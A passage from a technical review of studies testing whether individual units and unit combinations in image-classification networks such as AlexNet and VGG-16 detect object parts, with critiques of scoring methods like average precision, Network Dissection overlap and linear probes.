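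2. They treated every local peak in a unit's map as a detection, with the strength of the response as its score. The first guess at the box was the unit's receptive field, which in layer 5 covers most of the object.
3. They adjusted the box with a regressor, a formula fitted to examples. It predicts the part's centre, width and height from the position of the peak and the 3 × 3 block of responses around it. Each pairing of a unit and a part had its own regressor.
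4. They removed duplicate boxes and compared the rest with the labelled ones.

A detected box $A$ counted as correct if its overlap with a labelled box $B$ was at least 0.4, where

$$\text{overlap}(A,B)=\frac{\text{area}(A\cap B)}{\text{area}(A\cup B)}.$$

This standard is fairly lenient, because two squares of equal size pass even if one is shifted sideways from the other by about 43% of its width.

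The score for a whole set of detections is average precision. The detections are ranked from the strongest response to the weakest. At each point in the list, precision is the share of detections so far that are correct, and recall is the share of all labelled examples found so far. Average precision is precision averaged over all levels of recall.

For example, suppose the photographs contain four wheels, and a unit's first, third and sixth detections are correct. The precision at these points is 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6. The unit misses the fourth wheel, which counts as zero. Average precision is then (1 + 0.67 + 0.5 + 0)/4, or 54%. A unit scores well only if it detects most of the wheels and its strongest responses rarely fall elsewhere.

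One unit often misses some of the ways a part can look, so Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues also pooled the detections of several units. Layer 5 has 256 units, too many to try every combination, so they used a genetic algorithm. It starts with 200 random combinations, keeps and recombines the ones with the highest average precision, and repeats this for 100 generations. For car wheels, the algorithm selected about 16 units on average across ten separate runs, and the runs reached almost identical scores.

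In layer 5, using the best single unit for each part gave a mean average precision of 19.0%. Pooling units chosen by the genetic algorithm raised this to 24.2%. Pooling the same number of individually best units gave only 18.8%, because these units often detected the same examples. Pooling all 256 units gave 9.2%, because most of them added false detections.

### How many parts the network detects

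The main network was the AlexNet trained first on ImageNet's class labels and then on object boxes. Its mean score over the 105 parts rose with every layer, from 9.6% in layer 1 to 14.4%, 19.1%, 21.1% and 24.2% in layers 2 to 5.

Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues counted a part as emerging if the best combination of units in layer 5 scored above 30%, which they called a generous threshold. 34 of the 105 parts met it. When they required only that a combination find more than half of a part's examples, regardless of false detections, 71 parts passed. So for at least 37 parts, the network has units that respond to many of the examples but also often to other regions of the same object, which means these units do not meet the definition of part selectivity.

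The count of 34 is for a network that was trained with object boxes, so the claim about learning parts from class labels depends more on the other networks in the study. The table gives their mean scores, in per cent, for the best combinations of units. For VGG-16, the columns are the last layers of its third, fourth and fifth blocks.

| Network | Training labels | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
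| AlexNet | Classes, then object boxes | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| AlexNet | Classes only | 20.0 | 21.5 | 23.2 |
| AlexNet | Scenes only | 17.5 | 17.6 | 18.1 |
| AlexNet | Object boxes only | 14.5 | 16.2 | 18.2 |
| VGG-16 | Classes, then object boxes | 12.9 | 21.5 | 26.1 |
| VGG-16 | Classes only | 12.4 | 19.6 | 22.1 |

The AlexNet trained only on class labels scored within about one point of the main network in every layer, and slightly above it in layers 3 and 4. Object boxes therefore explain little of the main network's result. The network trained on boxes alone did worse, probably because its photo collection was too small to train AlexNet well.

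The scene network learned to name places such as kitchens and beaches, and its score barely rose from layer 3 to layer 5. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues concluded that a network learns parts to the degree that its task needs them. In layer 5, the class-label network scored 5.1 points higher than the scene network, which supports this conclusion. But the scene network reached 18.1%, more than three-quarters of the class-label network's score. Its training photographs also contained people and cars, so it may have learned some of their parts. The study didn't include an untrained network, so we can't tell how much of the 18.1% required learning.

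### How the scoring favours large parts

Part of every score may come from the boxes rather than the units. The table shows the average precision (%) for selected parts in the main network.

| Part | Best layer 1 unit | Best layer 5 unit | Best layer 5 combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle body | 73.0 | 81.0 | 87.3 |
| Horse torso | 48.7 | 65.2 | 72.3 |
| Bicycle wheel | 14.2 | 57.1 | 63.2 |
| Cat head | 16.8 | 53.9 | 59.1 |
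| Person's head | 6.6 | 58.2 | 58.2 |
| Cow muzzle | 3.4 | 16.7 | 26.2 |
| Cat ear | 1.9 | 17.5 | 20.3 |
| Cat eye | 0.6 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Person's foot | 0.4 | 1.6 | 2.6 |

A layer 1 unit has a window 11 pixels wide and responds to edges or colours. It cannot recognise a horse's torso, yet one such unit scored 48.7% on that part, well above the threshold for emergence. The torso takes up much of every horse crop, so the regressor learned to draw a large box there. Without the regressors, layer 1 units scored zero on parts like this.

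A detector that ignored the photograph and always returned the entire crop would have an overlap equal to the part's share of the crop, so it would be correct for every part whose box fills at least 40% of the crop. Across the 105 parts, average precision correlated with the part's size relative to its object at 0.7. Some of the 34 parts may therefore have passed largely because they are big.

This objection does not apply to bicycle wheels and people's heads, which take up only about 20% of the object, so a box in a standard place would often miss them. The best unit for a person's head improved from 6.6% in layer 1 to 58.2% in layer 5, and adding more units to it did not help. Wheels and heads are the study's strongest cases for part selectivity, but the result for heads needs a comparison with an untrained network, because Baek and colleagues found face-selective units in networks with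 random weights.

Eyes, the best-known example from Zeiler and Fergus, scored poorly. For cats' eyes, the best combination scored 12.0% in layer 2 but only 5.6% in layer 5. The layers that supposedly detect parts were worse at locating eyes than an early layer whose units probably respond to small dark discs. Ears and muzzles scored higher, but still below 30%.

The researchers gave the units other advantages. They fitted the regressors and scored the detectors on the training set, whose photographs the network had also seen during training, so some of the improvement from combining units may be specific to those photographs. More importantly, they tested each part only on crops of its own kind of object. A "cow muzzle" unit that also fired on shoes would score just as well, since the cow crops contain few shoes. A full test of selectivity would count its responses to shoes as false detections.

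### Why the count may miss parts

In another respect, the method is strict, because it combines units by accepting every detection that any of them makes, so it cannot represent a part that requires several units to fire together.

Suppose one unit responds to small dark discs and another to fur. An eye on a cat's face activates both. The disc unit also fires on a button and the fur unit on the cat's back, so pooling their detections combines both units' errors. Requiring both units to fire at the same place would remove most of those errors. The next layer can do this because its filters add up weighted responses and can subtract those of units that signal something else.

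The 71 parts with recall above 50% could include many such cases. The network has units that respond when these parts are present, and other units may supply the information needed to reject the false detections. The study's low scores are good evidence against dedicated units for most parts, but much weaker evidence that the layer lacks the information needed to detect them. Testing for codes spread over many units requires a method that analyses all the units together.

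### What people saw in the top ten images

PASCAL-Part leaves out some parts, such as car door handles, so a unit that detected door handles perfectly would look useless in the first test. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues therefore asked two annotators to say, in their own words, what each layer 5 unit responded to. For every unit and every kind of object, an annotator saw the ten crops with the strongest responses, with the responding regions highlighted. If the same thing was highlighted in at least seven of the ten, the annotator named it.

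On average, 7% of the units, or 18 out of 256, responded to a part of a given kind of object. Another 3% responded to background such as grass or road, and 10% to other things, such as colours, pieces of a part and groups of neighbouring parts. Most units did not respond consistently to anything the annotators could name. On the questions both annotators answered, they chose the same type of answer 79% of the time.

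Yet these annotators found units for 59 of the labelled parts, compared with 34 in the first test. They also named 29 parts missing from the labels, including the spokes of a bicycle wheel and the neck of a bottle. The two methods largely agreed, since 24 of the 34 parts with units in the first test also had units in the second. Most of the others were either broad regions such as torsos, for which people preferred narrower words such as "belly", or sides of vehicles, which are hardly parts.

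The extra parts are mostly due to the easier test. Ten strong responses, like Zeiler and Fergus's nine, don't show whether a unit misses a part elsewhere or responds where the part is absent. Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues suggested that this had led earlier researchers to overestimate part detection.

One unit responded to the wheels of cars, the legs of cows and the paws of cats. Someone who saw only the car images would call it a wheel detector. But it may respond to some shape these parts share, or to the place where an object meets the ground.

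### Removing units and blacking out parts

The researchers also tested whether the network uses its part units. They set one unit's whole map to zero and measured the average fall in the score for the correct class:

$$\delta_j=\frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i\in I}\big(s_i-s_i^{\,j}\big),$$

where $I$ is the set of images of that class, $s_i$ the normal score for image $i$, and $s_i^{\,j}$ the score without unit $j$. They called a unit discriminative for a class if $\delta_j$ was more than two standard deviations of the values for all 256 units.

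On average, 9 of the 256 units qualified for each class. The average class score was 69.2 with all units in place. Removing the qualifying units together lowered it by 48.6 points, while removing the other 247 or so lowered it by 28.8. Some of this difference was to be expected, because the researchers had selected the qualifying units for their large individual effects on the same images.

The annotators classed 40% of these discriminative units, or about four of the nine, as part units, almost six times the share among all units. Another 30% responded to something else, mostly pieces or groups of parts, 4% to background, and 18% to nothing the annotators could identify. These results are direct evidence that the network uses units associated with parts. However, the researchers removed all nine units together, so it is unclear how much of the 48.6 points came from the part units.

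In a second experiment, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues left the network intact and blacked out one labelled part at a time. Wheels were the only part that mattered much for bicycles. Doors and wheels mattered most for cars, and windows mattered most for buses. Hiding the torso had a large effect for horses and cows and a smaller one for cats and dogs. The researchers suggested that this was because photographs of pets are often close-ups and dogs' bodies vary more than horses'.

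They found a correlation of 0.65 between how much a part mattered and how well the units detected it. They took this as confirmation that networks learn the parts that help with classification. But size could explain both. Larger parts scored higher in the detection test, with a correlation of 0.7, and blacking them out had more effect, with a correlation of 0.87. The standard formula for removing the influence of a third quantity gives

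$$\frac{0.65-0.87\times0.7}{\sqrt{(1-0.87^2)(1-0.7^2)}}\approx0.12.$$

Because the published correlations are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.24. Judging by linear correlation, more important parts are therefore at most slightly better detected than less important parts of similar size. Wheels and heads remain exceptions because they are fairly small but still important and well detected.

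A larger black patch also hides more of the object and adds a longer artificial edge, whether or not it covers a meaningful part. Blacking out arbitrary regions of the same size would have shown how much of the effect depended on the part. The patches also followed the parts' outlines exactly, which could make a part seem less important than it is, as with the sunglasses-shaped masks.

### Comparing units with outlined regions

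In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) proposed a more general test that uses no regressors or combinations of units. They merged several labelled image collections into one, Broden, which has labels for 234 parts as well as objects, scenes, materials, textures and colours. A cat's leg and a horse's leg both carry the label "leg", so the test can match a unit to a part that different animals share.

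For each unit $k$, the method finds a threshold that only 0.5% of its responses exceed, over all positions in all images. It enlarges the unit's map to the size of the photograph and marks the region above the threshold, $M_k(x)$. It then compares this with the region $L_c(x)$ that people labelled with concept $c$:

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}.$$

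This is the same overlap measure as before, but it applies to regions of any shape and is added up over the whole collection. A unit counts as a detector of the concept it overlaps most, if that overlap is more than 0.04.

To count as a match, marked and labelled regions with the same total area need to share only about 8% of it. The fixed threshold also makes some concepts harder to match than others. A concept that covers 10% of the pixels, for example, cannot score much above 0.05, because the unit marks only about 0.5% of all pixels. Bau and colleagues reported that changing the cutoff changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. The absolute number of "part detectors" is therefore less informative than a comparison between networks or layers.

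A longer account of the method, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), gives part counts for AlexNet trained on scenes. The counts come from people's descriptions of the image patches that activated each unit most strongly. The researchers used these descriptions to check the automatic labels. Layers 1 and 2 had no part units, layer 3 had 13 out of 384, layer 4 had 17 out of 384 and layer 5 had 16 out of 256. Units for whole objects were far more common, with 114 in layer 5.

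Bau and colleagues examined layer 5 of a scene network at different stages of training and found that object and part detectors began to appear after about 10,000 steps, which is roughly one pass through the training set at 256 images per step. The part detectors they counted were therefore not simply left over from the random starting weights.

They also applied the method to networks trained without human labels, on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles made from photographs or colouring grey ones. Most units in these networks matched textures, but both the jigsaw and the colouring network had units that detected people's heads. Some part units may therefore form without class labels. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) also reports interpretable units in both supervised and unsupervised models.

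### Are single units special?

All these counts assume that the individual unit is the right thing to examine. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) questioned this in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took random weighted sums of the units in a layer and found the images that gave the highest totals. For AlexNet and for a network that recognises handwritten digits, these images seemed to have as much in common with one another as the images that most strongly activated a single unit. They concluded that meaning lies in the layer as a whole rather than in its separate units.

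If any random mixture of units looks as meaningful as a single unit, we learn little about how the network organises its information from finding a "wheel unit". But Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and reported no counts, so Bau and colleagues tested the idea with labels, by rotating the responses in layer 5 of a scene network.

A rotation replaces each unit with a mixture of all the units, without losing any information. Take a layer with just two units, one responding to wheels with strength $w$ and the other to grass with strength $g$. Rotating the pair by 45 degrees gives

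$$\frac{w-g}{\sqrt{2}}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{w+g}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

Each new response depends on both wheels and grass, but adding or subtracting the two responses recovers the originals. For a full layer with responses $f(x)$, the rotated responses are $Qf(x)$, where $Q$ is the rotation. If the later layers first apply the reverse rotation, the network's output is unchanged.

Randomly rotating the units' responses reduced the number of different concepts with a detector by 80%. If meaning were spread evenly over all directions, the rotated responses should have matched about as many concepts as the original units. Partial rotations caused smaller losses, which grew with the degree of rotation. The drop also appeared in an AlexNet trained on ImageNet's class labels, although it was larger in a scene network, which started with more detectors.

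In the longer account, Zhou and colleagues tested whether a network can learn from rotated responses without being given the inverse rotation. They retrained the layers above layer 5 on a scene task. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated responses and 51.9% with the original ones. The rotation made individual units much harder to interpret, but the retrained layers could use the responses nearly as well.

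The same account may explain why Szegedy and colleagues reached a different conclusion. For some concepts, such as heads, the images that most strongly activated a random mixture looked highly consistent, but the mixture matched the labelled regions less well over the whole collection. A random mixture may reach its highest totals when one group of related units fires strongly, so its top images look alike even though its weaker responses follow no clear pattern. The two teams may also have studied different layers of AlexNet, so their results need not conflict directly.

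Single units are therefore better places to look for named concepts than random directions. But the rotation test counted concepts of all kinds and gave no separate result for parts. It also does not imply that every part has its own unit, or that a layer without part units lacks information about parts.

### Objects as the parts of scenes

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied whether a network learns the components of something when its training labels name only the whole. They used scenes, since a kitchen contains a stove and a sink much as a dog has a head and legs. They trained an AlexNet on 2.4 million photographs labelled with 205 kinds of scene and compared it with one trained on ImageNet.

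They first measured how much of a photograph affects each unit by covering parts of the photograph with patches 11 pixels wide, at about 5,000 positions. For pooled layer 5 responses in the ImageNet network, the area that affected a unit was about 70 pixels wide on average, compared with a theoretical 195. In layer 4, it was about 60 pixels wide, compared with a theoretical 131. In a close-up, though, a 60-pixel area could still include both an eye and a nose.

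Online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that most strongly activated each unit, named what the regions had in common and marked any that did not fit. Zhou and colleagues accepted a description if it fitted more than 75% of the regions, and around 60% of the units in each layer met this threshold. The ImageNet network had more part units than the scene network, and their share peaked around layer 4. The scene network had more units for whole objects, including 15 for buildings and six for different types of lamp, even though it was trained without object labels.

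The objects that the scene network detected were largely those that help to tell scenes apart. The number of units for each object correlated at 0.84 with how often that object was the most informative one for a scene category, but only at 0.54 with how often it appeared in photographs. Labels for whole scenes can therefore lead a network to learn some of the objects in them, which makes it more plausible that class labels lead to part units. However, a dog classifier has less need to detect eyes and noses separately, because they nearly always appear together, while objects can stand in many places within a scene.

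The scene network also had 115 units in pooled layer 5, almost half the total, that did not detect objects. Zhou and colleagues said some of these might represent textures or parts, or might not have finished learning.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

The 60 strongest regions give only slightly more information than Zeiler and Fergus's nine. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) showed in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs* how much such measures can overstate a unit's selectivity. They recorded responses to about 720,000 ImageNet photographs that AlexNet classified correctly.

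One unit in layer 6 responded strongly to monarch butterflies, but not to all of them. Of the 60 photographs that activated it most, 59 showed monarchs, a precision of 98%. But those 59 were only 5% of the 1,241 monarch photographs in the collection, and the unit did not respond at all to 72 of the others.

Lowering the threshold finds more butterflies but lets in other images. Gale and colleagues looked for the best compromise using a measure called informedness:

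$$\text{informedness}=\text{hit rate}+\text{correct rejection rate}-1.$$

The hit rate is the share of monarch photographs above the threshold, and the correct rejection rate is the share of other photographs below it. A perfect detector scores 1. The butterfly unit scored 0.82, but more than 99% of the photographs above its threshold did not show monarchs.

This is largely because monarchs are rare. Suppose the threshold lets through 99% of the monarchs and 17% of everything else, for an informedness of 0.82. About 1,230 monarchs and 122,000 other photographs would then pass. The unit is much more likely to exceed the threshold on a monarch than on another photograph, but only about 1% of the photographs that pass would show monarchs.

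Another popular index compares a unit's average response to one class with its average response to all the others. It can be just as misleading, because a unit that responds to only one photograph gets the highest possible score for that photograph's class, even though it misses every other example of the class.

Gale and colleagues also examined units that Network Dissection had identified as bus detectors. In a version of GoogLeNet trained on ImageNet, the unit with the highest overlap for "bus" scored 0.11, nearly three times the cutoff, but none of the 100 photographs that activated it most had a bus label. For the best bus units in VGG-16, buses made up about half of the top 100. Gale and colleagues concluded that the networks they studied do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers.

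The same conclusion does not necessarily follow for parts, because Gale and colleagues used only labels for whole objects. A unit that responds to the pattern on a monarch's open wings should miss monarchs with closed wings and fire on other insects with similar patterns. It would be a poor butterfly detector but might be a good detector of that pattern. Testing this would require labels for the pattern itself.

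Their warning about top images does apply to parts, however. In Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues' study, annotators linked 7% of units to parts based on strong responses alone, and the part units in the scene and ImageNet networks were also identified only from strong responses. The average precision scores are a stricter test because they account for misses and false detections, although only within crops of the right kind of object.

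### Newer part labels

Since these studies, researchers have produced much larger collections of part labels. *PartImageNet++ Dataset* compares several of them.

| Collection | Kinds of object | Kinds of part | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL-Part | 20 | 193 | 19,000 |
| PACO | 75 | 456 | 76,700 |
| PartImageNet | 158 | 609 | 24,000 |
| PartImageNet++ | 1,000 | 3,308 | 100,000 |

PartImageNet++ covers all 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 100 photographs for each. Researchers could use it to repeat the counts on the same classes and image collection a network was trained on. They could also count a "dog head" unit's responses to cars, shoes and hundreds of other things as false detections.

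The paper also uses the part labels to train networks. In one experiment with ResNet-50, adding them raised accuracy on ordinary photographs from 67.1% to 67.8%. Because these networks are trained with part labels, they cannot show whether parts emerge without them. The unit counts above come from older networks, mainly AlexNet and VGG-16, and do not establish how many part units a current network would have.

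The new collection also has limits as a test. All its labelled photographs come from ImageNet's training set, so a network trained on ImageNet would already have been trained on them. For most four-legged animals, the labels cover only the head, body, feet and tail. They could show whether a network has units for dogs' heads, but not whether it has separate units for dogs' eyes and noses.

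## Reading part locations from a layer

A layer can encode a part through several units responding together, and counting the individual units that detect wheels or muzzles misses such parts. To find them, researchers take all the units' responses at one position in the image, then either train a simple classifier to recognise the part from these responses or look for groups of similar responses.

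### How several units can encode one part

Fong and Vedaldi (2018) argued in *Net2Vec* that we should expect a layer to encode concepts through combinations of units, because a complex scene contains more things to tell apart than the layer has units. Broden, the labelled image collection used for Network Dissection, covers 1,197 concepts, but layer 5 of AlexNet has only 256 units. If the layer encodes most of these concepts, it must encode many of them in this way.

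Take again a unit that responds to small dark discs and one that responds to fur. The numbers in this table are invented.

| At this position | Disc unit | Fur unit | Disc + fur − 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat's eye | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| A coat button | 5 | 0 | −2 |
| A cat's back | 0 | 5 | −2 |

The sum in the last column is positive only for the eye. A linear probe computes a sum of this kind,

$$w\cdot f + b,$$

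where $f$ is the list of responses at one position, $w$ gives each unit a weight and $b$ is a constant. People supply labelled examples, and a training algorithm finds the weights that best separate eyes from everything else. The network's own weights stay fixed, so the part labels teach the probe and not the network.

Clustering doesn't need labels. It treats each list of responses as a point in a space with one dimension per unit, and groups points that lie close together. If a layer encodes eyes in a similar way in different photographs, their points may form a cluster. Both methods provide evidence about part correspondence as well as selectivity, because one set of weights or one cluster has to work for many different eyes.

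### Matching the same point on different objects

Long and colleagues tested correspondence with a network very similar to AlexNet, trained only on ImageNet's class labels. They used photographs of 20 kinds of object, in which people had marked keypoints such as a cat's left eye or nose. For comparison, they ran the same tests with SIFT, a hand-built descriptor that records the directions of the edges around a point. SIFT involves no training, so if it does well on a task, that task does not require learned parts.

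They began by replacing each 16 × 16 pixel patch of a photograph with the patch whose responses were most similar, from a database of at least a million patches, or with an average of the five most similar. The cat's eyes and nose were replaced by other eyes and noses, with different colours and shapes, and its fur by the fur of various animals. The replacements were more diverse in higher layers. These results suggest that the responses describe the centre of a unit's window in some detail, even though the window covers much of the image.

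**Keypoint transfer.** In the next test, the researchers aligned photographs of different objects of the same kind and copied the keypoints across. For each photograph they found 25 similar ones using layer 7. They then chose a displacement $w(p)$ for every grid position $p$ to minimise

$$\sum_{p}\lVert f_s(p)-f_t(p+w(p))\rVert+\beta\sum_{(p,q)}\lVert w(p)-w(q)\rVert^2 .$$

Here $f_s$ and $f_t$ are the responses (or SIFT descriptors) for the two photographs, and $p$ and $q$ are neighbours. The first term favours matches between similar features. The second makes neighbouring positions move together, so the alignment procedure itself helps keep the nose below the eyes. The predicted keypoint was the median from the five photographs that needed the least distortion. It counted as correct if it was closer to the marked point than a set fraction of the longer side of the object's box.

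| Features | Within 10% | Within 5% | Within 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 4 | 24.9% | 11.8% | 4.08% |
| SIFT | 24.7% | 10.9% | 3.55% |
| Copying from the nearest neighbour, without alignment | 19.9% | 7.8% | 2.35% |

Copying the positions without alignment gave four-fifths of layer 4's score at the 10% tolerance, because two cats in similar poses have their eyes in similar places. Zeiler and Fergus's comparison of five dogs had the same problem. Alignment with layer 4 added 5 points, but alignment with SIFT, which matches edges, added almost as much. The transfer result is therefore weak evidence that the network has learned parts.

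**Keypoint classification.** Long and colleagues gave a linear probe the position of a keypoint and tested whether it could identify which keypoint it was. They tried SIFT at five sizes, and the table gives the best SIFT result for each row.

| Accuracy (%) | Best SIFT | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 kinds of object | 51 | 20 | 47 | 54 | 56 | 54 |
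| Cats | 40 | 22 | 44 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Dogs | 38 | 17 | 38 | 47 | 51 | 50 |
| Bottles | 76 | 20 | 69 | 76 | 78 | 77 |
| Televisions | 78 | 29 | 72 | 77 | 76 | 75 |

The gap averaged 5 points but varied widely between objects. Layer 4 beat SIFT by 15 points for cats and 13 for dogs, but had little or no advantage for bottles and televisions. Edges may be enough to identify the corner of a television, whereas eyes and ears vary more. ImageNet's labels also distinguish over a hundred dog breeds, which may explain part of the gap for dogs.

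The rise from 20% in layer 1 to 56% in layer 4 is less informative, because some of it may come from the larger windows of later layers. A layer 1 unit's window is only 11 by 11 pixels. But larger windows alone did not help SIFT, which fell from 51% to 44% as its radius grew from 40 to 160.

**Keypoint prediction.** The hardest test was to find each keypoint without being given its position. The researchers resized each object's box to 500 × 500 pixels and trained a detector for each keypoint on 3 × 3 blocks of layer 5 responses, or on SIFT. They also used a prior, an initial guess based on where the keypoint lay in the most similar training image. They scored each position as $s^{0.9}p^{0.1}$, where $s$ is the detector's score and $p$ is the prior's. The table shows how often the best-scoring position was correct at the 10% tolerance, for ten of the 20 kinds of object.

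| Accuracy (%) | SIFT | SIFT with prior | Layer 5 with prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bottle | 25.7 | 44.0 | 66.1 |
| Bus | 21.7 | 42.6 | 62.0 |
| Car | 22.0 | 39.3 | 45.7 |
| Cat | 12.6 | 22.1 | 34.2 |
| Chair | 11.3 | 18.5 | 21.4 |
| Cow | 7.6 | 23.5 | 41.1 |
| Dog | 12.5 | 20.6 | 29.3 |
| Horse | 18.3 | 32.2 | 46.8 |
| Person | 15.9 | 26.7 | 47.1 |
| Train | 9.2 | 21.9 | 50.7 |
| Mean of all 20 | 15.7 | 28.4 | 42.5 |

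The prior accounts for much of SIFT's score, raising its mean by 12.7 points. With the same prior, layer 5 scored 14.1 points higher than SIFT. Position and pose alone cannot explain that gap, so it is much better evidence than the transfer test that the layer's responses distinguish parts. However, each layer 5 detector used a window 195 pixels wide, far larger than the patch a SIFT descriptor covered, so it could have located an eye partly from the nose and ears around it. Long and colleagues also didn't test an untrained network. The comparison with SIFT doesn't replace that test, because random filters with equally large windows might beat SIFT too.

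### Clusters of responses

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) looked for parts without using part labels. They ran VGG-16, trained on ImageNet's class labels, on cropped photographs of one kind of vehicle at a time. For each position in a layer, they recorded a list of the units' responses. They scaled the lists to the same magnitude and grouped them by similarity, ignoring where in the photograph each came from. After merging similar groups, they had 176 clusters for cars in the fourth pooling layer, which has 512 units. They called the clusters "visual concepts".

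Clusters were tested as part detectors by measuring how close the responses at each position were to a cluster's centre, then comparing the detections with keypoints that people had marked. The table gives mean average precision for the best single unit, the best cluster and a linear probe trained on the keypoint labels.

| Average precision (%) | Best single unit | Best cluster | Probe trained on labels |
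|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 38 | 45 | 58 |
| Motorbike | 35 | 45 | 56 |
| Bus | 42 | 49 | 68 |
| Bicycle | 40 | 50 | 57 |
| Train | 25 | 30 | 49 |
| Aeroplane | 26 | 30 | 53 |

Clusters did better than single units for all six vehicles, even though there were fewer clusters to choose from. For car wheels, the three scores were 86%, 92% and 97%, so a single unit was almost enough. For headlights, they were 38%, 41% and 76%. The layer therefore contains information about headlights that neither its single units nor its clusters capture, so a low single-unit score is poor evidence that a layer lacks information about a part.

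When the lists were not scaled to the same length, the average precision of 512 unmerged car clusters fell from 48% to 35%, below that of the best single units. Wang and colleagues inferred that the relative strengths of the responses matter more than their overall strength.

Many clusters covered a part from only one viewpoint. When the researchers scored each car keypoint only in its best viewpoint, the clusters' mean score rose from 45% to 67%. Choosing the best viewpoint would raise the score somewhat in any case, but side and front views of a wheel evidently do not always fall into the same cluster, which limits how far the result supports part correspondence.

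The method does not model how parts are arranged, so the clusters reflect similarities between the network's own responses. The grading was generous, however, because a detection could count as correct up to 56 pixels from the marked point in a photograph whose short side was 224 pixels. The researchers also made a denser set of part labels, on which the clusters for cars scored 53% and single units 36%. Some of these labels describe an appearance, such as an oblique line on the windscreen, instead of a part that people would name. Some clusters matched several similar-looking parts, such as front and side windows, or background such as sky and railway tracks.

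### Methods that add an arrangement

The next two methods also model where parts lie relative to one another. Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, used photographs labelled only by class and a network pretrained on ImageNet. In each photograph, they found the pixel that most affected the response of each unit in the last pooling layer, which gave them one possible part location per unit.

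They then looked for units whose locations kept a regular layout. For a single view of a bird, such as the side view, the method chooses ten units and minimises

$$\sum_i\sum_p\lVert \mu_{i,p}-a_i-d_p\rVert^2 ,$$

where $\mu_{i,p}$ is the location for unit $p$ in photograph $i$, $a_i$ is a reference point on the bird and $d_p$ is the unit's preferred offset from it. A unit that always responds 40 pixels above the reference point fits perfectly. A unit that responds to leaves fits badly, because leaves can be anywhere, so the method drops it. The result is a set of five views for each species, each with ten units and their offsets.

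Simon and Rodner cut out image patches at the chosen locations, gave them to a new classifier along with the whole image, and measured how well it identified the species or breed. They did not measure how accurately the method locates parts.

| Accuracy (%) | Whole image only | With randomly chosen units | With constellation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, AlexNet | 52.2 | 60.3 | 68.5 |
| Birds, VGG-19 | 71.9 | 79.4 | 81.0 |
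| Dogs, AlexNet | 55.9 | 63.3 | 68.6 |

With VGG-19, randomly chosen units produced 7.5 of the 9.1 points gained, and selecting units with a regular layout added the other 1.6. Much of the gain may come from giving the classifier close-ups of the bird, including an estimated crop of the whole bird that the researchers added in the bird tests. The layout comes from the added model, which keeps only units that fit a regular layout. Birds' heads have a fairly regular position on their bodies, so units that follow heads will fit whether or not the network's later layers use that regularity.

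Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2018), in *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph*, dropped the assumption that one unit stands for one part. A unit might respond to a horse's head and also to its neck, so they split each unit's responses into several patterns, up to 40 per unit in VGG-16. They linked each pattern to up to 15 patterns in the next selected layer up if the patterns kept a steady distance from one another across photographs.

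Suppose the average position of a horse-face pattern is (100, 60) and that of an ear pattern in the layer below is (90, 30). If the face appears at (140, 80) in a new photograph, the method expects the ear at

$$(90,30)-(100,60)+(140,80)=(130,50).$$

It then searches near that point for a strong response and treats responses that fit no pattern as noise. The output is a graph in which each node is a pattern and the links record the patterns' relative positions. The method needs no part labels, but the researchers first trained the network further on images cropped using object boxes.

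The test of whether a pattern followed one part measured how much the pattern's distance from the head, back and tail of birds varied between photographs. For VGG-16, this variation averaged 0.064 of the image's diagonal for the patterns and 0.140 for the original units. The comparison is biased towards the graph, because the method selects patterns with steady relative positions, which is close to what the test measures.

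A second test is harder to explain this way. Zhang and colleagues used three labelled examples of a head to connect the patterns to that part, and located birds' heads with an average normalised error of 0.086. A standard detector given the same three examples and all the object boxes had an error of 0.413. A version of the method that used part labels to choose the patterns did no better, with an error of 0.092. The network's responses must therefore contain considerable information about heads, but the low error also depends on the spatial model, and the test does not separate the two contributions.

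In *Keeping Parts Honest*, Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026) compared two ways of discovering parts by grouping the same features from a vision transformer, a network whose layers exchange information between all the patches of an image. One method found large parts and their sub-parts together, while the other found the same number of parts at a single level. Agreement with keypoints marked on birds was 35.0 for the single-level method and 51.0 for the method that found both, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and chance gives about 0. Because the features were the same, the entire improvement came from the grouping.

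### Learning the weights from outlined parts

Fong and Vedaldi used labels to find the best combination of units for each concept in Broden. For an image $x$, their method marks the positions where

$$\sum_k w_k\,\mathbf{1}\big(A_k(x)>T_k\big)>0 .$$

Here $A_k(x)$ is the response of unit $k$ at the position, and $T_k$ is the unit's threshold, set as in Network Dissection. Suppose a spoke unit has a weight of 2, a tyre unit 1 and a face unit −2. A position where the spoke and tyre units fire scores 3, so the method marks it as part of a wheel, while a position where the tyre and face units fire scores −1 and is left unmarked. The method learns one weight per unit from a set of images with outlined wheels, then predicts an outline for each new image.

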